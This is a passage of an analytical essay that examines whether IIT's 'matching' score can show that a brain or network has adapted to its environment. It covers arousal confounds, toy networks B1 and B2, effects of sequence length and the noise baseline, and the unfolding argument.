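Arousal is the most serious of these problems. *Emotional arousal due to video stimuli reduces local and inter-regional synchronization* reports that exciting videos make some rhythms in scalp recordings less synchronised, and less synchronised activity can look more diverse whatever the video shows. In the 2022 mouse study, the effect of natural clips remained after the researchers adjusted for running and pupil size, but it was larger in sessions when the mice ran more. Stronger responses accounted for about 59% of the overall effect. In the 2023 study, some of the odd results in layer 6 largely disappeared when the mice were running.

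Eye movements have received less attention. People watching a film look from one face or object to another, and every movement changes what reaches the retina, whereas noise has nothing in particular to look at. Mensen and colleagues dealt with eye movements best, by showing still images briefly and asking people to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen.

Boly and colleagues argue that any regularity lost in scrambling, including simple low-level statistics, is part of what makes a film meaningful. This is fair for matching, since a causal feature can be as simple as a process that makes neighbouring points similar. But a high score may then reflect only the simplest regularities, which are common to almost every environment.

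### Would an unadapted brain respond differently?

Suppose a cell averages the brightness of 100 neighbouring pixels. In noise where each pixel is randomly black (0) or white (1), the average typically strays from 0.5 by only 0.05. In a film, the same patch may show bright sky in one scene and a dark coat in the next, so the average moves across most of the range from 0 to 1. The activity of a network of such cells would therefore vary much more during the film than during the noise, even though the network had not adapted to films or their content.

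The comparison between film and pixel noise is therefore weak evidence of adaptation. Phase-scrambled clips are a stricter test because they keep the coarse changes in brightness. Yet a cortex adapted only to edges in general could still respond more diversely to any natural clip than to its scrambled version. The clips were also not always close to the animals' surroundings. For example, the mice in the 2023 study saw standard film clips from Orson Welles's *Touch of Evil*.

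None of these studies varied adaptation itself. A study could do so by showing the same stimuli to brains adapted to different environments, much as the simulation tested B1 and B2 in both environments. Researchers could film the world from a mouse's view on the ground and a hawk's view in the air, then show both films to both species. If each species had higher differentiation for its own kind of film, the pattern could not be explained by one film being more interesting or one brain having richer activity. Both species would have to see both films clearly, since a blurred film would produce less varied activity in any brain.

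The effect of learning would be easier to test. Boly and colleagues suggest using differentiation to follow a person as they acquire expertise, or to detect whether someone understands sentences in a foreign language. Two groups could each learn a different language and listen to recordings of both languages before and after the lessons. Since the recordings would stay the same, any rise in differentiation would have to come from a change in the listeners. If differentiation rose mainly for the language each group had learned, general alertness probably wouldn't explain it, although people may still pay more attention to speech they understand.

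## When a matching score misleads

Even if researchers could calculate matching exactly for a brain instead of estimating it from recordings, a high score wouldn't prove that the brain had adapted to its environment, and a low score wouldn't prove that it hadn't. Some of the reasons come from Mayner and colleagues' own examples, and others follow from the formula.

### Threes that nothing generates

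Network B1 responds to pairs and triples of active sensors, and its own environment, E1, generates both. In the variant that Mayner and colleagues call E1b, a second generator of pairs replaces the generator of triples, so every triple there is accidental. In E3, every stimulus is equally likely. According to IIT, B1 can have the same experience of a triple in all three environments, although only E1 contains a generator of triples that the experience could refer to.

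Accidental triples are common in E1b. In a row of eight sensors, a pair can start at any of seven positions, so two generators have 7 × 7 = 49 combinations of positions. In 12 of these, six with each generator's pair on the left, the pairs share one sensor and form a triple. So when both generators are active, they produce a triple about 24% of the time. If the new generator is active as often as the one it replaced, a triple appears alone in about 13% of all stimuli, ignoring background noise. The figure is 21% in E1 and 2% in E3.

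Mayner and colleagues report no matching score for B1 in E1b, but a simple count suggests that the score would be high. The table shows how many stimuli contain a pattern that activates one of B1's detectors, again ignoring the background noise in E1 and E1b.

| | E1 | E1b | E3 (random stimuli) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 53% | 64% | 32% |
| B1 without its response to triples | 31% | 55% | 20% |

B1 exceeds the random rate by a wider margin in E1b than in E1, so its score could well be higher in the environment where its response to triples corresponds to no cause. Removing that response roughly halves B1's advantage over random stimuli in E1, but slightly increases it in E1b, from 32 to 35 percentage points. This advantage is only a rough guide to matching, which also depends on how rich and varied the triggered structures are. But the difference suggests that comparing two similar networks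 could reveal a useless sensitivity that a single score would not.

In E3, the formula gives the right answer. The environment's stimuli are no different from the random baseline, so the expected difference is zero. An estimate from a few trials would probably still be positive, because matching is the largest difference over several stretches of the sequence. If the true difference were zero for two stretches, but chance independently made each estimate +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate would average +0.5.

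Mayner and colleagues point out that an animal could expose an accidental triple by acting on its environment. Suppose sensors 3, 4 and 5 are on, and the animal pushes whatever is activating sensor 3 one place to the left. If a single object activates all three sensors, the whole object moves, and sensors 2, 3 and 4 are on. If the triple is really two overlapping pairs, only the left-hand pair moves, and sensors 2 to 5 are all on. An animal that only watched couldn't tell the difference from that one stimulus, although it might eventually by counting how often triples occur. B1 and B2 have no motors, so they can't run this test.

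A high matching score is also harder to interpret because animals change their surroundings as well as adapt to them. For example, people learn to recognise the letter A, but they also print it in shapes that are easy to recognise. A reader's brain might therefore match a page of text partly because other people designed the page for brains like the reader's.

### Small brains, simple surroundings and sleep

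A system's size affects its matching score. Suppose a small nervous system has an average perceptual differentiation of 8 for its own environment and 2 for noise, while a large brain has 510 and 500. Matching is 6 for the small system and 10 for the large one, although the large brain hardly distinguishes its environment from noise.

Mayner and colleagues also define a perceptual differentiation capacity, the total that all possible stimuli could trigger. If the capacities in this example were 10 and 1,000, dividing matching by capacity would give 0.6 for the small system and 0.01 for the large brain. These ratios would compare more fairly how well each fits its environment, but the matching formula doesn't include this division.

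Simple surroundings can also keep the score low. An animal living in a dark, uniform cave might have everything it needed to find food and avoid danger there, but the cave would offer few stimuli to trigger different structures. Moving the animal to a richer place might raise its score while making it less likely to survive.

A system must also be strongly connected to its environment to have a high matching score. This isn't guaranteed in a real brain, where 85–90% of the connections to the primary visual cortex come from within that area and fewer than 1% come from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes. During dreams the brain largely disconnects from the senses. A dreaming person may have a rich cause-effect structure, but outside stimuli trigger almost none of it, so matching is close to zero. Matching may have been high an hour earlier and will be high again in the morning,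 even though the brain's wiring barely changes in that time.

### Rare dangers

The formula does not account for survival, so a structure counts equally whether a passing cloud or a predator triggers it.

The formula counts each part of the structure only once, at its highest value, so a cause that appears a hundred times may add no more than a cause that appears once. But a cause that never appears adds nothing. If one stimulus in 1,000 comes from a predator, the chance of at least one predator stimulus is 0.4% in a sequence of four, 10% in a sequence of 100, and 63% in a sequence of 1,000. In a short test, the structures that the animal needs to escape the predator would therefore usually add nothing to the score.

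Even if the predator appears, its contribution to the matching score depends on the size of the structure it triggers. A noctuid moth's ear has only two receptor cells for sound, and the circuit behind them might add very little to the score even though it saves the moth's life. Something that doesn't affect survival could add much more.

### Sequence length, random baselines and representative stimuli

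A simple case shows how strongly the length of the sequence affects the score. Suppose a network has eight sensors, and only four of the 256 possible stimuli trigger any structure in it. Each of the four triggers a different structure with a value of 10, so the most that any sequence can trigger is 40. The environment produces only these four stimuli, all equally often. After $k$ stimuli, the chance that a particular one has appeared is $1-(3/4)^k$ in the environment and $1-(255/256)^k$ in noise. The expected advantage over noise is therefore

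$$40\left[1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k\right]-40\left[1-\left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^k\right]$$

| Number of stimuli | Environment | Noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.3 | 0.6 | 26.7 |
| 15 | 39.5 | 2.3 | 37.2 |
| 256 | 40.0 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 0.8 |

The environment soon triggers every response it can in the network, and noise then slowly triggers those responses too. Mayner and colleagues prove that no environment can indefinitely stay ahead of noise in the number of different responses it has triggered. If the network can also respond to patterns that its environment never produces, noise eventually triggers more.

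Matching uses the largest difference, which is 37.2 here, but a researcher who could present only four stimuli would get 26.7. The number of stimuli can also change which of two environments ranks higher. If an environment had forty equally common patterns that each triggered a separate structure with a value of 6, four stimuli would trigger less than in the example above (23 instead of 27), but 15 stimuli would trigger almost twice as much as 15 do in that example.

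A matching score also depends on the kind of noise used as the baseline. In the uniform noise that Mayner and colleagues use, each sensor is on half the time. If each sensor were on only 30% of the time, the patterns that activate B1's detectors would occur 20% less often, and those that activate B2's would occur 36% more often. This would tend to raise B1's scores and lower B2's, even though neither the networks nor their environments had changed. Uniform noise is a reasonable baseline because it makes every stimulus equally likely, but others would be reasonable too.

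A practical test can only use a short sample of stimuli, so Mayner and colleagues stress that the sample should be representative of the environment. They suggest that high perceptual differentiation, growing quickly as the sequence gets longer, is a sign of a representative sample. Relying on this sign is risky in a test for adaptation, because a researcher who chose film clips that produced a lot of differentiation in a mouse could not then use the high score as evidence that the mouse fits its environment. It would be safer to choose the clips before recording any brain activity, for example by taking random moments from a camera carried through the mouse's habitat.

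### What the demonstration left out

Several choices in the demonstration with B1 and B2 could also affect the scores. Mayner and colleagues' selection rules limited the analysis to at most 322 of the 8,191 possible sets of units, or about 4%. They chose sets with connection patterns that, according to earlier work on IIT, help explain the experience of space and objects. For each set, they looked for causes and effects only among units directly connected to it, and they narrowed the candidates further based on thorough searches of a few examples.

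The totals leave out relations among four or more distinctions, which could change them a great deal. The 115 distinctions found in the network without input form about 6.9 million possible groups of four, although many of these may not form relations. Shortcuts like this are acceptable in a demonstration, and the same ones applied to both networks, so the comparison between B1 and B2 is more reliable than the size of any one score.

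### Matching without adaptation, and adaptation without matching

Tononi and Boly write that a system with high matching must have internalised some causal features of its environment through evolution, development and learning. The hand-wired networks B1 and B2 show that a system can have high matching without such a history. The same wiring would get the same score whether it came from selection, design or luck.

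A system can also adapt without matching. Seven lines of animats played the easiest block task perfectly with modular networks that had no complex. Without a complex, there is no cause-effect structure for a stimulus to trigger, so these animats' matching would be zero.

The "extrinsic" measure that Mayner and colleagues suggest for computers would also suit systems like this. Tononi and Boly expect that a large language model would score highly on such a measure when given text like its training data, although they believe it experiences nothing. An extrinsic score may be the better guide to whether a system has adapted, because it can be high whether or not the system is integrated.

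### The unfolding argument

The modular animats are an example of a more general problem. Take a network with feedback that has four units and runs for ten steps. An engineer can build a separate copy of the units for each step and let signals pass only from one copy to the next. The result has 40 units and no feedback, but it turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use this equivalence against theories that identify consciousness with a particular causal structure. Their argument has four premises:

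1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which ultimately depend on people's reports of what they experience.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feedforward network that responds to inputs in the same way, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart unless it examines their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because how the brain produces consciousness is what they are trying to find out.

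According to one argument, IIT is either false or untestable. Suppose a surgeon replaces a person's sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant that sends the rest of the brain exactly the same signals as before. The person still reports enjoying the sound of rain, but according to IIT the implant does not contribute to the experience as the original areas did.

Integration can also increase without changing behaviour. Doerig and colleagues describe inserting a highly integrated device into a feedforward network, then adding a feedforward stage that reverses the device's effect on the signals. The outputs stay the same, while integrated information can be as high as the designer likes. If stimuli from the environment triggered more varied states in the device than noise did, matching would rise too, with no benefit to the system.

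Defenders of IIT, including Tononi and Boly, deny that behaviour should decide the question. In *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) likewise call for a science of causal structure that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that consciousness as IIT defines it would have no effect on anything measurable, including what people report. In that case we could not trust reports of experience, even though IIT takes its starting points from experience.

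*A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* raises a different objection, that a fixed feedforward network can't reproduce a network whose connections change quickly with experience. This matters for brains, which learn all the time. But over a limited period, a large enough feedforward network given the whole history of inputs could still produce the same outputs.

The premise about brain activity seems the weakest, because the argument fails if researchers can legitimately use internal measurements to test a theory of consciousness. Whether they can is still in dispute. The dispute hardly matters for a claim about adaptation, because a biologist can open up two systems and find that one has feedback and the other doesn't without deciding whether either is conscious.

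*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a noisy four-unit network that had feedback with a feedforward chain. Integrated information was 0.28 bits in the network with feedback and zero in the chain, but the two had identical inputs and outputs, so no number of tests on those could distinguish them. But recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four.

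Researchers record only a tiny fraction of a brain's neurons, and incomplete recordings can leave the amount of integration almost unknown. In one case, with one of four units unrecorded, the data were compatible with any value from 0 to 1.13 bits, nearly the whole possible range.

He and colleagues also found that a tiny change in a network can abruptly change its integrated information, for example from 1.13 to 0.33 bits. This is less worrying for matching, because matching adds up parts of the network's full cause-effect structure, and the same tiny change altered that structure by only 0.02%.

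Applied to adaptation, the unfolding argument means that systems with identical fitness can have very different matching scores, unless scarcity favours feedback. Doerig and colleagues accept that it often does, because feedforward networks usually need many more neurons than networks with feedback, but they add that feedforward networks are more efficient for some tasks, including image recognition. If so, even strong pressure to save neurons could produce a visual system with little feedback.

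### What the triggered structures are about

Even when a network has adapted to its environment, a high matching score does not show whether its internal structures represent anything outside it. *Consciousness and Content from the Perspective of the Integrated Information Theory* (Negro, 2023) compares several views of what determines a mental state's content, or what it is about. One view is that the content is whatever in the world causes the state, so the worm's diacetyl-sensitive neurons would stand for diacetyl. Another is that the content depends on how the rest of the system uses the state, so the same neurons could stand for food, because the worm uses them to find it.

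According to Negro, IIT holds that the content of an experience is its cause-effect structure, so the content would be the same even if the structure had arisen by accident and never had any contact with the world. Evolution may have shaped the structure to fit the environment, and matching measures that fit, but the fit doesn't give the structure its content. This is why Negro places IIT among the theories in which consciousness explains content, whereas most other scientific theories of consciousness start from representations and try to explain what makes some of them conscious.

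Negro also argues that cause-effect structures aren't representations in the usual cognitive-science sense, which requires a representation to serve some function for the system. Silent neurons contribute to a structure because of what they could do. But Negro notes that some philosophers might count any systematic correspondence with the world as representation, so the disagreement is partly about what "representation" means.

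Matching is a poor measure of accuracy, because a percept with no counterpart in the environment can add as much to the score as one that has a counterpart. Suppose B1 detects a triple in E1b where there are really two overlapping pairs. A theory based on causes or uses can call this a mistake, whereas IIT holds that the percept has exactly the content it would have in E1 and only lacks a referent.

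Matching can also leave out useful responses. People decide more quickly whether a face is famous if the same face has just appeared too briefly for them to notice it. Many neuroscientists would say that the brain represented the face unconsciously. Negro suggests that, according to IIT, the neurons responsible may lie outside the complex, so their activity is about a face only to an outside observer. These neurons may be well adapted and improve what the person does, but matching would not count them.

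Mayner and colleagues accept much of this, since they see perception as closer to an adaptation than to a representation. On their view, an interpretation only has to work well enough. In one of their examples, B1 would perceive even E3, which is pure noise with no spatial structure, as spread out in space, because B1's wiring imposes that order. They still expect animals that have adapted to the same surroundings to perceive many of the same things. These include regularities found almost everywhere, such as the similarity of neighbouring points, and things that hold together, such as animals and plants. Tononi and Boly say that finding out what is really there requires examining the causes in the environment directly. Other people can check, for instance, that the friend whose face I see has a certain size and weight.

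This view is more cautious than the claim that perceptions mirror the world, but it makes the missing measurement more important. Whether an interpretation works well enough depends on what happens to the animal that acts on it, and the matching formula doesn't include that outcome.

### Measurements that would make a score informative

To use matching as evidence of adaptation, researchers would need to test systems adapted to different environments in each of those environments, as they would with brain recordings. If they also reported each network's capacity and used several sequence lengths and kinds of noise, they could see whether the ranking depended on any of these.

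Researchers would also need to measure fitness separately from matching. In an evolved animat with enough sensors, they could remove one connection at a time and record how far both matching and the task score fell. If the connections that contributed most to matching also contributed most to the task score, this would be good evidence that the animat's internal structure helped it survive. If removing a connection reduced matching but not the task score, that part of the structure might have no use. Repeating the tests with rare but serious dangers would show whether the animat needed some connections that contributed little to matching.

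Altering the stimuli could show which regularities matter. Mayner and colleagues suggest shuffling a text's paragraphs, sentences, words or letters and measuring how much differentiation falls each time. If shuffling the words reduced differentiation but shuffling the paragraphs did not, the reader's brain would be responding to sentences rather than to the story.

Scrambling changes only the stimuli, though, so testing whether a system responds to causes would require changing the environment. Researchers could let networks evolve in E1, where the triples are real, and then move half of them to E1b. The networks would need to be able to push objects, and treating an accidental triple as a single object would need to lower their score. If selection favours structures that correspond to causes, the networks in E1b should gradually lose their response to triples or learn to check each one by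 pushing it, while those left in E1 should keep responding.
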